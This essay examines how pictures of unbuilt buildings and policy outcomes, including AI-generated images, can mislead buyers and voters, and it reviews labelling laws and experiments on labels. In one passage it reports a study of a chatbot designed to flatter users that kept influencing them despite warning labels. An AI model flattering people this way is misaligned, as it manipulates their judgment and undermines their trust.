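Suppose a developer is selling top-floor flats in a new block. The brochure shows a sunny living room with a clear view over a park. The picture shows the room, window and park accurately, and the photograph used for the view is only a month old, but another company plans to build a twenty-storey tower between the block and the park.

The picture can mislead buyers even if it is true today and the tower belongs to someone else. The flat does not exist yet, so buyers will take the picture to show what they can expect when they move in, and a park view may be the reason they choose the top floor. The FTC recognises that accurate statements can mislead if they create an expectation that an omitted fact, in this case the tower, would correct.

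How much the developer should disclose depends on how firm the plan is. None of the rulings above decided a case like this, but their reasoning suggests the following:

| What the developer knows about the tower | A fair way to show the view |
|---|---|
| Nobody has proposed one | The present view, without a promise that it will last |
| An application is awaiting a decision | The present view, with a prominent note about the application beside it |
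| It has permission, but work has not started | A view with the tower in place, or the present view beside an equally prominent warning |
| It is under construction | A view with the tower in place |

The second row is the most debatable. The Redrow decision suggests that a developer should not treat a pending application as though it had succeeded, so a picture showing the finished tower might make it look certain when the council could still refuse it. But leaving out the application would suggest that the view is secure. A short factual note about the application avoids both errors, and the developer could add a second picture with the tower as a plain grey block.

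Some developers would object that buyers can look up planning applications, which are public. This objection carries some weight, particularly when the buyers are professional investors, because the FTC considers whether omitted information is available elsewhere. It is less persuasive for ordinary buyers, who may not think to search for plans on a neighbouring site, whereas the developer would normally have studied them. Aview lost after making a similar argument about site visits.

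The duty to warn about future buildings makes most sense for a specific plan that the developer knows about or would have found with ordinary care. Requiring a warning about every building that might someday go up would be unreasonable, because any view in a growing city could disappear within thirty years, and a brochure that listed all the possibilities would help nobody. A general line such as "views may change" would do little good, because it would be equally true of a flat whose view was safe. The label "Artist Impression" did not help Century Legend for much the same reason.

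An AI system could produce this misleading picture even if the requester didn't intend to deceive anyone. If the system is given a current photograph from the site and asked for a bright living room, nothing in the photograph or the request would lead it to add the tower. It would probably also fill the room with sunlight that the tower would block. The developer would still be responsible under the British code, where the likely effect on buyers matters and good intentions are no defence. Checking the generated room against the architect's drawings would not catch the mistake, because the tower is someone else's project and isn't in those drawings.

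## How do pictures of a policy's results persuade, and what rules cover them?

Consumer-protection rules rarely cover a campaigner's picture of a car-free street, but people may sign a petition or vote because of it. In experiments, pictures of hoped-for results have modestly raised support for a policy, while pictures of feared results have had much less consistent effects.

### Car-free streets and a $500 billion bill

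In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about an invented transport bill. According to CarSifu's *AI images boost support for sustainable transportation*, the bill would have spent $500 billion and replaced half of the country's car lanes with bus lanes, bike lanes and wider pavements. The researchers made it ambitious and antagonistic to see whether pictures could help a proposal likely to divide people.

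For each of the bill's three parts, participants first saw a Google Street View photograph of a busy street. One group then read a short text about the outcome, another saw a simple cartoon-like drawing of it, and the third saw a photorealistic picture that the researchers had made by altering the photograph with DALL-E 2. Participants then rated their support from 1 to 10. Study 1 took about two minutes, and the analysis covered 1,486 people.

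| Study 1 | Text | Simple drawing | AI picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support, all participants | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Average support, Republicans | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign a petition | 17.6% | 16.7% | 32.5% |

The AI pictures raised average support by 1.0 point compared with text, or about a third of a standard deviation. Simple drawings raised it by 0.6 points, which suggests that a campaigner could get much of the benefit from a picture that specifies few details.

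The results by party complicate this reading. Republicans rated the bill slightly lower with drawings than with text. CarSifu reports that Democrats averaged 6.7 with either text or drawings and 7.5 with AI pictures, while Independents averaged 5.4 with text, 5.6 with drawings and 6.1 with AI pictures. Within each party, drawings barely changed the ratings, while AI pictures added between 0.7 and 1.1 points. The text group contained more Republicans than the drawing group (102 of 506, against 72 of 491), but that explains only about 0.1 of the 0.6-point overall gap between them. The rest may come from an uneven split of Democrats and Independents, or from an error in the reported figures. The photorealistic pictures raised ratings both overall and within each party, but the effect of the drawings is uncertain.

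The petition result is also based on few people, 27 of the 83 Republicans who saw AI pictures and 18 of the 102 who read text.

In their preregistered Study 2, Dubey and colleagues recruited 1,600 people and used new pictures made with Stable Diffusion. They found the same overall result. The pattern among Republicans was similar, though not every difference was statistically significant. Participants also rated how well the material helped them imagine the bill's outcomes, with averages of 8.4 for AI pictures, 7.0 for text and 6.6 for drawings. People who saw the AI pictures were more likely to think the bill would improve their lives (6.0, against 5.2 for text and 5.4 for drawings).

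The imagination ratings measure how easily people could picture an outcome, not whether they pictured the right one, so a participant could give the highest rating while picturing a street that no city would ever build.

The researchers did not tell participants that AI had made the pictures. They acknowledge that the images differed in ways other than realism, such as colour and how much they stood out, although the drawings and AI pictures were similarly colourful. In *Visualizing greener cities*, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether the pictures' composition, people or story might explain their success. They also ask whether it matters who makes and shares an image, which is often unclear on social media.

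Every AI picture showed the policy succeeding. No group saw an empty bus lane or a queue of cars on the next street, so the study cannot show how people would respond to a more balanced set. Campaigners helped with the pictures. Zach Katz, the artist with a waiting list for pictures of car-free streets, supplied prompts for DALL-E, and Rethink35, a group that opposes widening the I-35 highway in Austin, commented on the Stable Diffusion images. Their help probably made the pictures more like those in real campaigns, but it also means the experiment tested responses to advocates' preferred version of the future.

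Nobody in either study had to pay for the bill or vote on it. In *Sustainable policies get a boost from AI-generated visuals*, Dubey told Walsh that the next step would be a field experiment with real petitions or policies.

A later study in Vienna, Bierkle and Reisenbichler's *Zukunftsbilder in der Raumplanung* (2025), offers some support. People rated AI pictures of redesigned streets above the existing streets and found them about as attractive as conventional renderings, though approval varied strongly from picture to picture. Bierkle and Reisenbichler concluded that the pictures were most useful early in planning, when people are still discussing what they want, and less suitable for detailed technical work.

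### Pictures and stories of feared futures

Campaigners also depict what will happen if their side loses. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, tested such pictures in three experiments with 2,580 Americans. They added AI images of floods, wildfires and hurricanes to a short call for climate action, then asked people to rate their willingness to make personal sacrifices from 1 to 7.

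In the first experiment, willingness to make sacrifices averaged 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with a schematic image and 4.5 with a highly realistic one. The gain from the realistic image was not statistically significant, and the second experiment found no significant effect from either kind of image. Realistic images made people more afraid, sad and guilty, and these feelings were associated with greater willingness. But the images also made people feel pressured, which led to anger and counterarguments, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

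In the third experiment, Bünzli and Eppler asked people where they thought the realistic image came from. The 148 participants who took an unlabelled image for a photograph averaged 4.9, about the same as the text-only group's 4.8. Those who suspected AI or were unsure averaged 4.3. The researchers could not assign suspicion at random, so people who already disliked climate policy may have been quicker to doubt the picture. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because if the three groups were about equal in size, everyone who saw the unlabelled image averaged roughly 4.5, still below the text-only group.

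Dubey and colleagues asked about a bill, whereas Bünzli and Eppler asked about personal sacrifice, which is harder to win support for. Viewers may also have become more suspicious of AI images between the two projects. These differences could explain the results, so the two projects don't establish that hopeful pictures persuade and frightening ones do not.

Experiments with written futures suggest that persuasion also depends on the topic. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. In one experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. The exercise made both risks feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject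 did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Against the same comparison, it shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite security but only 0.16 on science funding. The shift on science funding was not significant when compared with using the system to write about something unrelated.

On science funding, the effect on attitudes came almost entirely from people who said they knew little about the subject. Familiarity made less difference to attitudes in the satellite experiment. If the science funding result also applies to pictures, a depiction of a policy would be most persuasive to the people least able to judge whether there is any evidence for it.

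In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or AI-written letters from 2050. Some letters were presented as coming from the parent's own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, and using the child's name made no difference. The letters also made a good climate future seem less likely.

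These results suggest that a vivid depiction does not necessarily determine what its viewers think. A misleading one can still do harm, because a small shift in opinion can decide a close vote.

### Correcting a bias or adding one

Dubey and colleagues argue that people undervalue changes they cannot imagine. Katz made the same case to Streetsblog in *This Artificial Intelligence Bot Is Designing Better Streets Than Some Engineers* (2022): "Ultimately, change is only possible if you can imagine it." On this view, voters without a picture lean toward the existing street because they can see it every day and have only a vague idea of the alternative.

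*Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (Andersson, McGowan and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence for status quo bias. In the study, 800 people in Ireland rated a town centre with one car lane, bike lanes and a pedestrian square. Half read that the layout already existed and half that it was a proposal. People liked the same layout less when it was described as a proposal, and this difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver. Those judging the proposal also looked first for possible drawbacks, such as harm to businesses.

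Support for transport policies often rises once they are in place. Davis (2024), in *Change in support before and after implementation of controversial measures*, cites road pricing in London and Stockholm and 20 mph speed limits in Edinburgh. This fits the idea that people overestimate the drawbacks beforehand. However, cities are more likely to keep policies that work, so support may rise less often than the well-known examples suggest.

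The objection to the pictures is that they replace one bias with another. A view of a finished street can show trees, cyclists and a tram at a glance, but it cannot easily show the tax bill, three years of construction or a delivery driver's longer route. It also shows only the improved street, leaving out any traffic that has moved elsewhere.

Some of these hidden drawbacks are smaller than opponents expect. *Disappearing Traffic?* (Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin, 2002) reviewed more than 70 cases in which cities had taken road space away from cars. In half of them, at least 11% of the traffic on the affected roads disappeared without turning up on nearby streets, because people changed how, when or whether they travelled. A picture of gridlock on every neighbouring road could therefore be just as misleading as one with no cars. But an 11% reduction still leaves most of the traffic on the affected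 roads or nearby streets.

The bias against change justifies showing a benefit clearly, but not showing more benefit than the evidence supports. There are also less one-sided ways to correct the bias. In the Irish study, people's opinions became more positive after they read further information about matters such as traffic, businesses and access for disabled people, particularly if they were judging a proposal.

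Campaigners can also point to places that have already made the change. In *Learning about successfully implemented sustainability policies abroad increases support*, Americans who learned about urban planning in Paris or Bogotá increased their support for similar policies at home by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is close to the gain from Dubey and colleagues' AI pictures, although the two studies used different measures. A photograph of a street in Paris shows something that happened, but the campaigner still has to explain why the same change would work in Austin. Campaigners can also be selective, showing schemes that succeeded and leaving out those that failed.

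### How often the forecasts come true

Some campaigners do have a forecast behind their picture. Large transport projects provide the best-known record of how reliable such forecasts are.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The average overrun was 28%, and for rail it was about 45%. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), by the same researchers, compared the forecast and actual use of 210 projects. Rail passenger forecasts were too high by 106% on average. For half of the road projects, traffic was more than 20% above or below the forecast.

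Suppose a city expects 1,000 passengers an hour at a new tram stop, and an artist draws that many on the platform. If the forecast were off by the average error for rail, about 485 people would turn up. The picture would show about twice as many people as the stop would attract, even though the artist followed the official forecast. An overrun of 28% on a $500 billion bill would mean finding another $140 billion or rebuilding fewer streets.

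Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that error alone could not explain the cost underestimates and that promoters were strategically misrepresenting the figures. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) dispute this in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, showing that the same pattern can arise without dishonesty. If a government picks the projects that look best from many honest but imperfect estimates, it will tend to pick those whose estimates happen to be too favourable, so the finished projects will disappoint on average.

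Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, argue that using early estimates as the baseline exaggerates the error, because those estimates often describe a different project from the one eventually built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the estimate at the time of the decision is the right baseline, because decision-makers relied on it. That reply is persuasive for judging pictures, since voters also act on what they see before the vote and a later revision comes too late to help them.

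Road forecasts look better in a larger and more recent sample. *The Changing Accuracy of Traffic Forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below the forecast on average, and the typical error in either direction was about 17%. An "after" picture based on a traffic model for an ordinary road may therefore show roughly the right number of cars. A picture of crowded platforms on a new rail line needs more caution. Most such pictures on social media aren't based on any forecast.

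### A second Biden term

On 25 April 2023, the day President Joe Biden announced his campaign for re-election, the Republican National Committee released a 30-second video about what might happen if he won. It included the question "What if the weakest president we've ever had were reelected?" The Washington Examiner (2023) describes four sets of images, on foreign policy, the economy, the border and crime. Press Herald's *Republicans counter Biden announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video* (2023) reports that the images were accompanied by voices that sounded like news reporters. The video depicted China invading Taiwan, 500 regional banks closing, large numbers of migrants crossing a river, and troops on the outskirts of San Francisco.

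According to PetaPixel's *Republicans Launch Entirely AI-Generated Ad Attacking President Biden* (2023), the committee disclosed its use of AI in the YouTube description and in a small notice in the corner of the video, which read "Built entirely with AI imagery".

The video was arguably honest in form, since "what if" introduces a supposition and attack advertisements are a familiar genre. Few viewers probably believed that soldiers had already closed San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023) called the scenarios "pretty obviously fictional", though it also noted that the images looked real.

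But the video also implied, without offering evidence, that re-electing Biden would make these events much more likely. The imitation news reports and the exact number of banks made the scenario sound more like a forecast than a hypothetical. The AI notice explained where the images came from, but not why anyone should expect the events. By the test set out earlier, the video probably conveyed more certainty than its makers could support, although showing this would require asking viewers what they took from it.

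No one could check the prediction afterwards, because Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024 and the second term shown in the video never began. Many political depictions share this problem, because voters see only the results of the option they choose.

### The gap in the rules

Within days of the video's release, Representative Yvette Clarke proposed a federal law to require disclosure of AI content in political advertisements, Bloomberg Government reported. The Republican committee had already disclosed its use of AI but faced few other restrictions, according to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Enters Political Arena*.

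American advertising law does not fill the gap. The FTC regulates deception in commerce, and no general federal law requires political advertisements to be true. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' advertisements, though stations can refuse those from parties and outside groups. State laws against false political claims can conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot measures, such as a false claim about what a zoning measure would do.

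State laws on election deepfakes mostly protect real people from fabricated words and actions. A 2019 Texas law covers videos made with intent to deceive that appear to show "a real person performing an action that did not occur in reality". It applies if someone distributes the video within 30 days of an election to influence the result. According to PetaPixel, the Republican video includes a shot of Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris celebrating their victory. That shot might fit part of the definition, but the "what if" and the AI notice would make an intent to deceive hard to prove. The shots of closed banks and troops would fall outside the law because they do not show an identifiable person doing anything.

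Some states have broader disclosure laws. Michigan's, from 2023, requires a notice on political advertisements generated wholly or substantially with AI, whether or not they imitate a candidate. Such a law could cover a picture of an imagined street as well as a fake speech, but it requires only a notice that AI was used, not evidence for the prediction. Stricter laws are vulnerable in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive AI content about elections.

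The judges had good reason to be cautious. If officials could punish implausible pictures of a policy's effects, the government could decide which criticisms of its own plans were plausible. Experts disagree about many forecasts, and Flyvbjerg's findings suggest that official ones do not deserve automatic trust. This is a strong argument against legal penalties for bad predictions, but a weaker one against asking campaigners to voluntarily state the basis for their pictures, or against AI developers setting their own limits on political persuasion.

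Britain's rules have a similar gap. Parties cannot buy advertisements on television or radio, and election law forbids certain false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. But the advertising code enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) exempts claims whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. A campaign could therefore put up posters of an imaginary high street before a local referendum without having to show the ASA any evidence.

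The code does apply to advertisements by central and local government, as long as they do not concern party policy. In 2024 the ASA ruled against Transport for London's radio advertisements for the city's low-emission zone. The advertisements said that the zone had cut nitrogen dioxide by almost half in central London, but did not make clear that the figure was relative to a modelled estimate of pollution without the zone. If a council advertises a new bus lane with a picture of clear air and empty roads, it may have to produce its evidence, while opponents who campaign against the lane in a referendum can show a traffic jam without producing any.

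## Is a label enough to keep such a picture from misleading?

In November 2026, a Zillow listing for a house in Cheboygan, Michigan, included pictures of a craftsman-style home with two dormer windows, a flagstone path and a rocking chair on the deck. The real building was a derelict cabin with rubbish on the floor, falling drywall and a hole in the back the width of a double doorway. Tangermann reported that the asking price was $80,800 and that the property had apparently failed to sell for $23,000 in 2020. The listing also included photographs of the cabin as it stood and the disclaimer "Concept images are for inspiration only and do not represent completed work."

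The warning was accurate, and a buyer who read it and clicked through the photographs would not have expected to move into the cottage. But the listing also presented the pictures as illustrating the home's "future potential", and according to Tangermann, the house in them would not fit on the cabin's foundation. A buyer could know that the cottage did not exist and still wrongly believe that the cabin could be renovated into it.

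Loc (2026), in *AI-enhanced property photos raise transparency concerns*, reported that British agents too were using AI to repaint walls in listing photographs, add lawns that do not exist and make "dusk shots", in which a house glows against an orange and violet sky. TechRadar's *I tried to work out which photos in this Rightmove property listing* described a year of complaints on Reddit about fixings, furniture and structural changes that the real homes lacked.

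Visiting a home exposes most of these changes, but not everyone can visit. *Are AI-enhanced images on rental listings fair or misleading?* (Butcher, 2026) describes Holly and Richard, who were moving to London and had to do almost all their viewings remotely, under pressure to bid quickly. Holly began to notice immaculate rooms and suspiciously perfect lighting. A renter like Holly depends on the picture and whatever label comes with it.

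### Origin labels and status labels

An *origin label* is a notice of how someone made a picture, such as "AI-generated". A *status label* is a notice of whether the thing in the picture exists, has approval or is only an idea. The Michigan warning was mainly a status label. The two kinds vary independently, as these examples show:

| Picture | Origin label | Status label |
|---|---|---|
| Towers in the Marina, from a one-sentence prompt | AI-generated | Imaginary, no application |
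| A six-storey block, generated from the approved drawings | AI-generated | Approved, not yet built |
| The same block in a conventional rendering | None | Approved, not yet built |
| A photograph of the finished block, with a parked van removed by AI | AI-modified | Built |

The pictures of the Marina towers and the approved block carry the same origin label, although the block has planning permission and the towers have no plans. Two pictures of the block show the same building at the same stage, but only the AI-generated one gets an origin label. A neighbour who relied on these labels might trust the conventional rendering more, even though conventional renderings in Sheffield and Dublin left out roads, railings and tram lines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as supplying a category rather than evidence about the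 item itself.

A neighbour who reads the status label "Approved, not yet built" learns that the block will probably exist, but not whether it will look like the picture or whether its shops will open. A status label can also go out of date, since a council may refuse an application the week after a developer posts the picture. It needs a date and, ideally, an application number that viewers can look up.

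### What European law requires

The labelling duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act concern how content was made. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and professional users must visibly label deep fakes. Most of the article took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, and that deadline has now passed.

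The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, includes an optional icon in three variants. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* lists one for fully generated content, one for partly modified content, and a basic AI marker to which users can add text. A developer could add "proposed building, no permission yet" to the basic marker, but Article 50 does not require it.

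A picture of an imagined building on a real street can be a deep fake if its audience would take it to be authentic or truthful. The Commission's July guidelines include no example of a proposed building, but their reasoning suggests that whether such a picture counts as a deep fake depends on the setting.

Judges in an architecture competition expect renderings, so a photorealistic entry probably wouldn't mislead them. The same picture would probably mislead people if the developer posted it on social media without a caption, because some viewers would think the building already exists. The European Commission tells users to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the picture, rather than an average viewer. That includes children and people who know little about AI. Users do not have to anticipate strangers reposting the picture to a wider audience.

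A brochure captioned "proposed building" is a harder case. Buyers will not mistake the picture for a photograph, but the definition of a deep fake also covers content that falsely appears truthful. One of the Commission's examples is an AI picture in an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is, so a picture of a block with balconies it will never have could be a deep fake despite the caption. The developer would then have to disclose the use of AI, but buyers would not learn from this that the balconies are false. According to the guidelines, a label does not legalise misleading advertising, so the developer would still be responsible for the false balconies under other rules.

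The Act also leaves out many pictures that can mislead in the same way. A deep fake has to be AI content, so even a flattering conventional rendering needs no label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label either. Work that is evidently satirical needs only a light disclosure that does not spoil it, but the Commission excludes from this rule anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. The mocking post about the Marina might not qualify, since some supporters of housing thought the towers were a good idea.

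### Altered listings and content credentials

California's *AB 723*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets buyers compare an altered image with the original. Estate agents who advertise a property for sale with a digitally altered image must put a reasonably conspicuous notice on or beside it, with a link or QR code to the unaltered version. The law covers changes that add, remove or alter elements of the image, in brochures as well as online (The Real Deal, *AB 723 takes effect cracking down on fake listing photos*, 2026), but exempts minor lighting and colour edits (AGORA, *California AB 723*, 2025).

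The law covers sales, and a bill before a California State Assembly committee in 2026 proposed extending it to rentals. Tangermann reports that Wisconsin will require disclosure from January 2027 and that the Canadian province of Manitoba plans to ban all AI images in property listings. A complete ban would have stopped the Michigan cottage picture, but it could also stop accurate pictures, such as the mock-up of a standard bathroom that the British advertising regulator suggested to Taylor Wimpey.

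The Michigan seller had already done much of what California requires by describing the pictures as concepts and showing the real cabin. A link to the original lets buyers see what has changed, but they still have to work out whether the change is possible. A home that nobody has built may have no original to link to. The developer could link to a photograph of the empty plot, but buyers could not tell from it which parts of the picture follow the drawings.

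Content credentials, a more technical form of origin label, are signed records attached to a file under a standard called C2PA. They can include the AI tool, the author and the editing history (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). The signature helps software detect later tampering. However, a screenshot does not keep the record, and some platforms remove it when people share the file.

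These fields describe the file, not the building, so they cannot show whether a picture matches the approved plans. The standard lets makers add their own fields, so a developer could include an application number and a list of drawings. The signature would then show who made those statements, but not whether they were true.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels modestly reduce belief in false pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had called misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After a distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

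In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. In the second, the largest reduction (0.34) came from a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. Since every image was misleading, the experiments could not measure how labels affect people's responses to honest images.

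Höltervennhoff and colleagues filled that gap in April 2025. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

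| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | More people wrongly rejected it | More people correctly rejected it |
| Human-made image | No clear difference | More people wrongly believed it |

Labels made participants only slightly better at rejecting false claims shown with AI images. They correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it was only about the image.

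If people treat pictures of proposals the same way, labels could mislead them about which developer to trust. One developer might use AI to add brick to a carefully surveyed model and label the result. Another might publish an unlabelled conventional rendering that leaves out the neighbouring houses. Neighbours could then doubt the labelled picture, even though it is more accurate.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar spillover among 877 German Instagram users. Participants saw twelve posts, half with AI images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. In the two groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labelled. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. The labels "AI-generated" and "misleading" both had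 this effect.

Experiments on AI labels have had conflicting results. The Debrief reported on a study of more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. Whether a label raises or lowers credibility may depend on the subject and on what people think AI is good at.

A label can also mislead when AI made only part of a picture. In experiments with 4,976 people, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made readers rate both true and false headlines as less accurate, because they assumed AI had written them entirely. Similarly, a neighbour might take "AI-generated" to mean that a model invented the whole block, when it added only the sky and people. A label reading "building from the approved drawings, sky and people by AI" would avoid that mistake.

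### Do labelled messages still persuade?

A label can tell people where a message came from without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who the author was. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

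People can believe a label without it changing how much they are persuaded. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label, but the group's support rose by about as much as that of people who saw no label (an estimated difference of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points either way). The study used unfamiliar policies and evidence-based arguments, so the result may not hold for an emotional picture of a familiar street.

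Experiments suggest that a vivid video can also keep influencing people despite a warning. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky studied fake videos that carried warnings. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants and used fake confessions to crimes or moral wrongs. Many participants relied on the video when judging guilt, despite the warnings. In a separate study of fake videos of politicians, described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks reduced belief in the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The ill feeling had mostly faded by the end of the week, but that may be too late if the video appears the day before a vote.

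Origin labels probably help less with proposals than with faked records. In many of the experiments on belief, participants judged whether something had happened, and learning that AI made the picture is good evidence that no camera recorded the event. But people looking at a picture of a proposed building usually know already that no camera recorded it. They want to know whether the building will have six storeys and whether the pavement will get any sun, and learning that AI made the picture does little to answer either question. An origin label may still help people who know how generators work by reminding them that some details are invented.

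Labelling can also harm the person who does it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A developer who expects to lose trust by labelling an accurate picture has a reason to leave the label off, or to hire an illustrator who will flatter the scheme without AI.

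None of these experiments tested a status label such as "no planning permission". Such a label seems likely to work better, because it gives viewers information they want, and Wittenberg and colleagues found that adding a warning about misleading content strengthened an AI label. But it may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A basic AI notice did not change how they saw the chatbot. Notices that named the flattery made people trust it slightly less, but the chatbot still influenced them. Similarly, a viewer might accept that a park is only an idea and still vote as though it will be built.

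### Showing uncertainty inside the picture

A label does not change the picture, so a street full of invented detail looks just as definite as before. Makers can also show within the picture which details are unsettled.

The simplest method is to put the original photograph next to the altered one, at the same size and from the same viewpoint. Viewers can then spot a missing tram line or a widened road. This works best for checking the site and its surroundings, and less well for judging feasibility, as the Michigan cabin shows. The label experiments above did not give people the original, so they don't show whether California's links help.

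Another method is to show several versions. A generator can produce ten façades for the same six-storey block in a few minutes. If the height stays the same while the windows and materials change, viewers can see which parts of the design are settled. The versions need to differ in ways that matter, because a set that varied only the brick and showed sunshine in every picture would suggest that the sunshine was certain.

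Pictures of a policy's effects should match the forecast. In San Francisco's districts of small houses, an honest "after" picture of twenty lots might show nineteen unchanged and one with an added home. A second picture could show the outcome in a weaker market. The maker would still need to explain that nobody knows which lot will change.

Some experimental evidence supports showing a range, though it comes from charts and not street scenes. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed people a series of possible outcomes one after another. For some questions, such as how reliably one quantity would exceed another, viewers judged the odds more accurately than from static charts. A slideshow of possible streets might have a similar effect, but a street contains far more to compare than a chart, and viewers may remember only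 the one they liked best.

Makers can also show the proposal in bad weather and in its first year. The six-storey block could be shown on a wet January afternoon, with saplings in place of full-grown trees and two of the shops still empty. British landscape assessments often show planting both when it is new and about fifteen years later. Producing the extra view with an AI system takes almost no extra work, but a model tuned to make attractive pictures may brighten the weather, so someone has to check the result. An opponent could misuse this method by publishing only the January picture, so the fairest arrangement is to show both views together, at equal size. Downes and Lange did not test how people would respond to a picture of a wet day.

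### Rough drawing and its limits

A loose drawing style can signal that a design is still open. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996), Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues asked architects and architecture students to compare a sketch-like rendering with a shaded image and a standard computer plot. Participants tended to favour the sketch for presenting early drafts and the more exact pictures for finished designs. They were trained to read drawings, so the study does not show that an untrained neighbour would understand a sketchy line to mean that the design is undecided.

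A sketch may also be less persuasive, as the transport-bill experiment suggested. A campaigner who gives up realism for honesty may therefore lose some persuasiveness without knowing how much clearer the picture has become.

Style can mislead too. An image generator can render an invented building as a pencil sketch, but the sketch will still show a definite number of windows, even if no one has decided how many there will be. A rough style is honest only where the design is still undecided, so it is dishonest to use a watercolour to hide the results of a finished shadow study.

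The most informative picture may therefore mix styles. The existing street could remain a photograph, the agreed shape of the block could be a plain grey volume, and undecided balconies could be dashed lines. Cropping off the caption would not remove the grey block or the dashed lines. The picture would look less attractive than a finished rendering, which is partly intended but is also a reason few sellers would choose it voluntarily.

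### Lessons from lost buildings

Archaeologists have a similar problem when they reconstruct a building that no longer exists. They may have its foundations and a few carved stones, but a computer model needs a roof, and a realistic picture makes the guessed roof look as certain as the excavated wall. The London Charter is a set of principles for computer-based visualisation of cultural heritage. Under its 2009 version, makers should make clear whether a picture shows the existing state of a site, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how much factual uncertainty there is.

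Under the charter, makers should also document how they got from the sources to the picture, including their interpretations and creative decisions, a record heritage specialists call *paradata*. The charter does not prescribe one visual style, so an archaeologist might use transparent walls for the uncertain parts, publish two possible roofs or explain the choice in notes. As a professional standard, it does not test whether visitors understand the result, and following it does not guarantee that they will.

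The same approach suits proposals, with plans and forecasts in place of ruins. For the six-storey block, a short list of assumptions might read:

- **From the drawings:** height, width, position and the number of storeys.
- **From a study:** shadows at noon on 21 December.
- **Assumed:** every shop has a tenant, and the trees are fifteen years old.
- **Not decided:** façade material, balconies and paving.
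- **Left out:** the loading bay on the side street.

This list covers much of what the labels "AI-generated" and "artist's impression" leave out, and it would be just as useful beside a conventional rendering. A neighbour could ask to see the shadow study, and a councillor who cares about brick would know to ask for a planning condition on it. Writing the list also makes the developer look at details that a generator may have added without anyone noticing.

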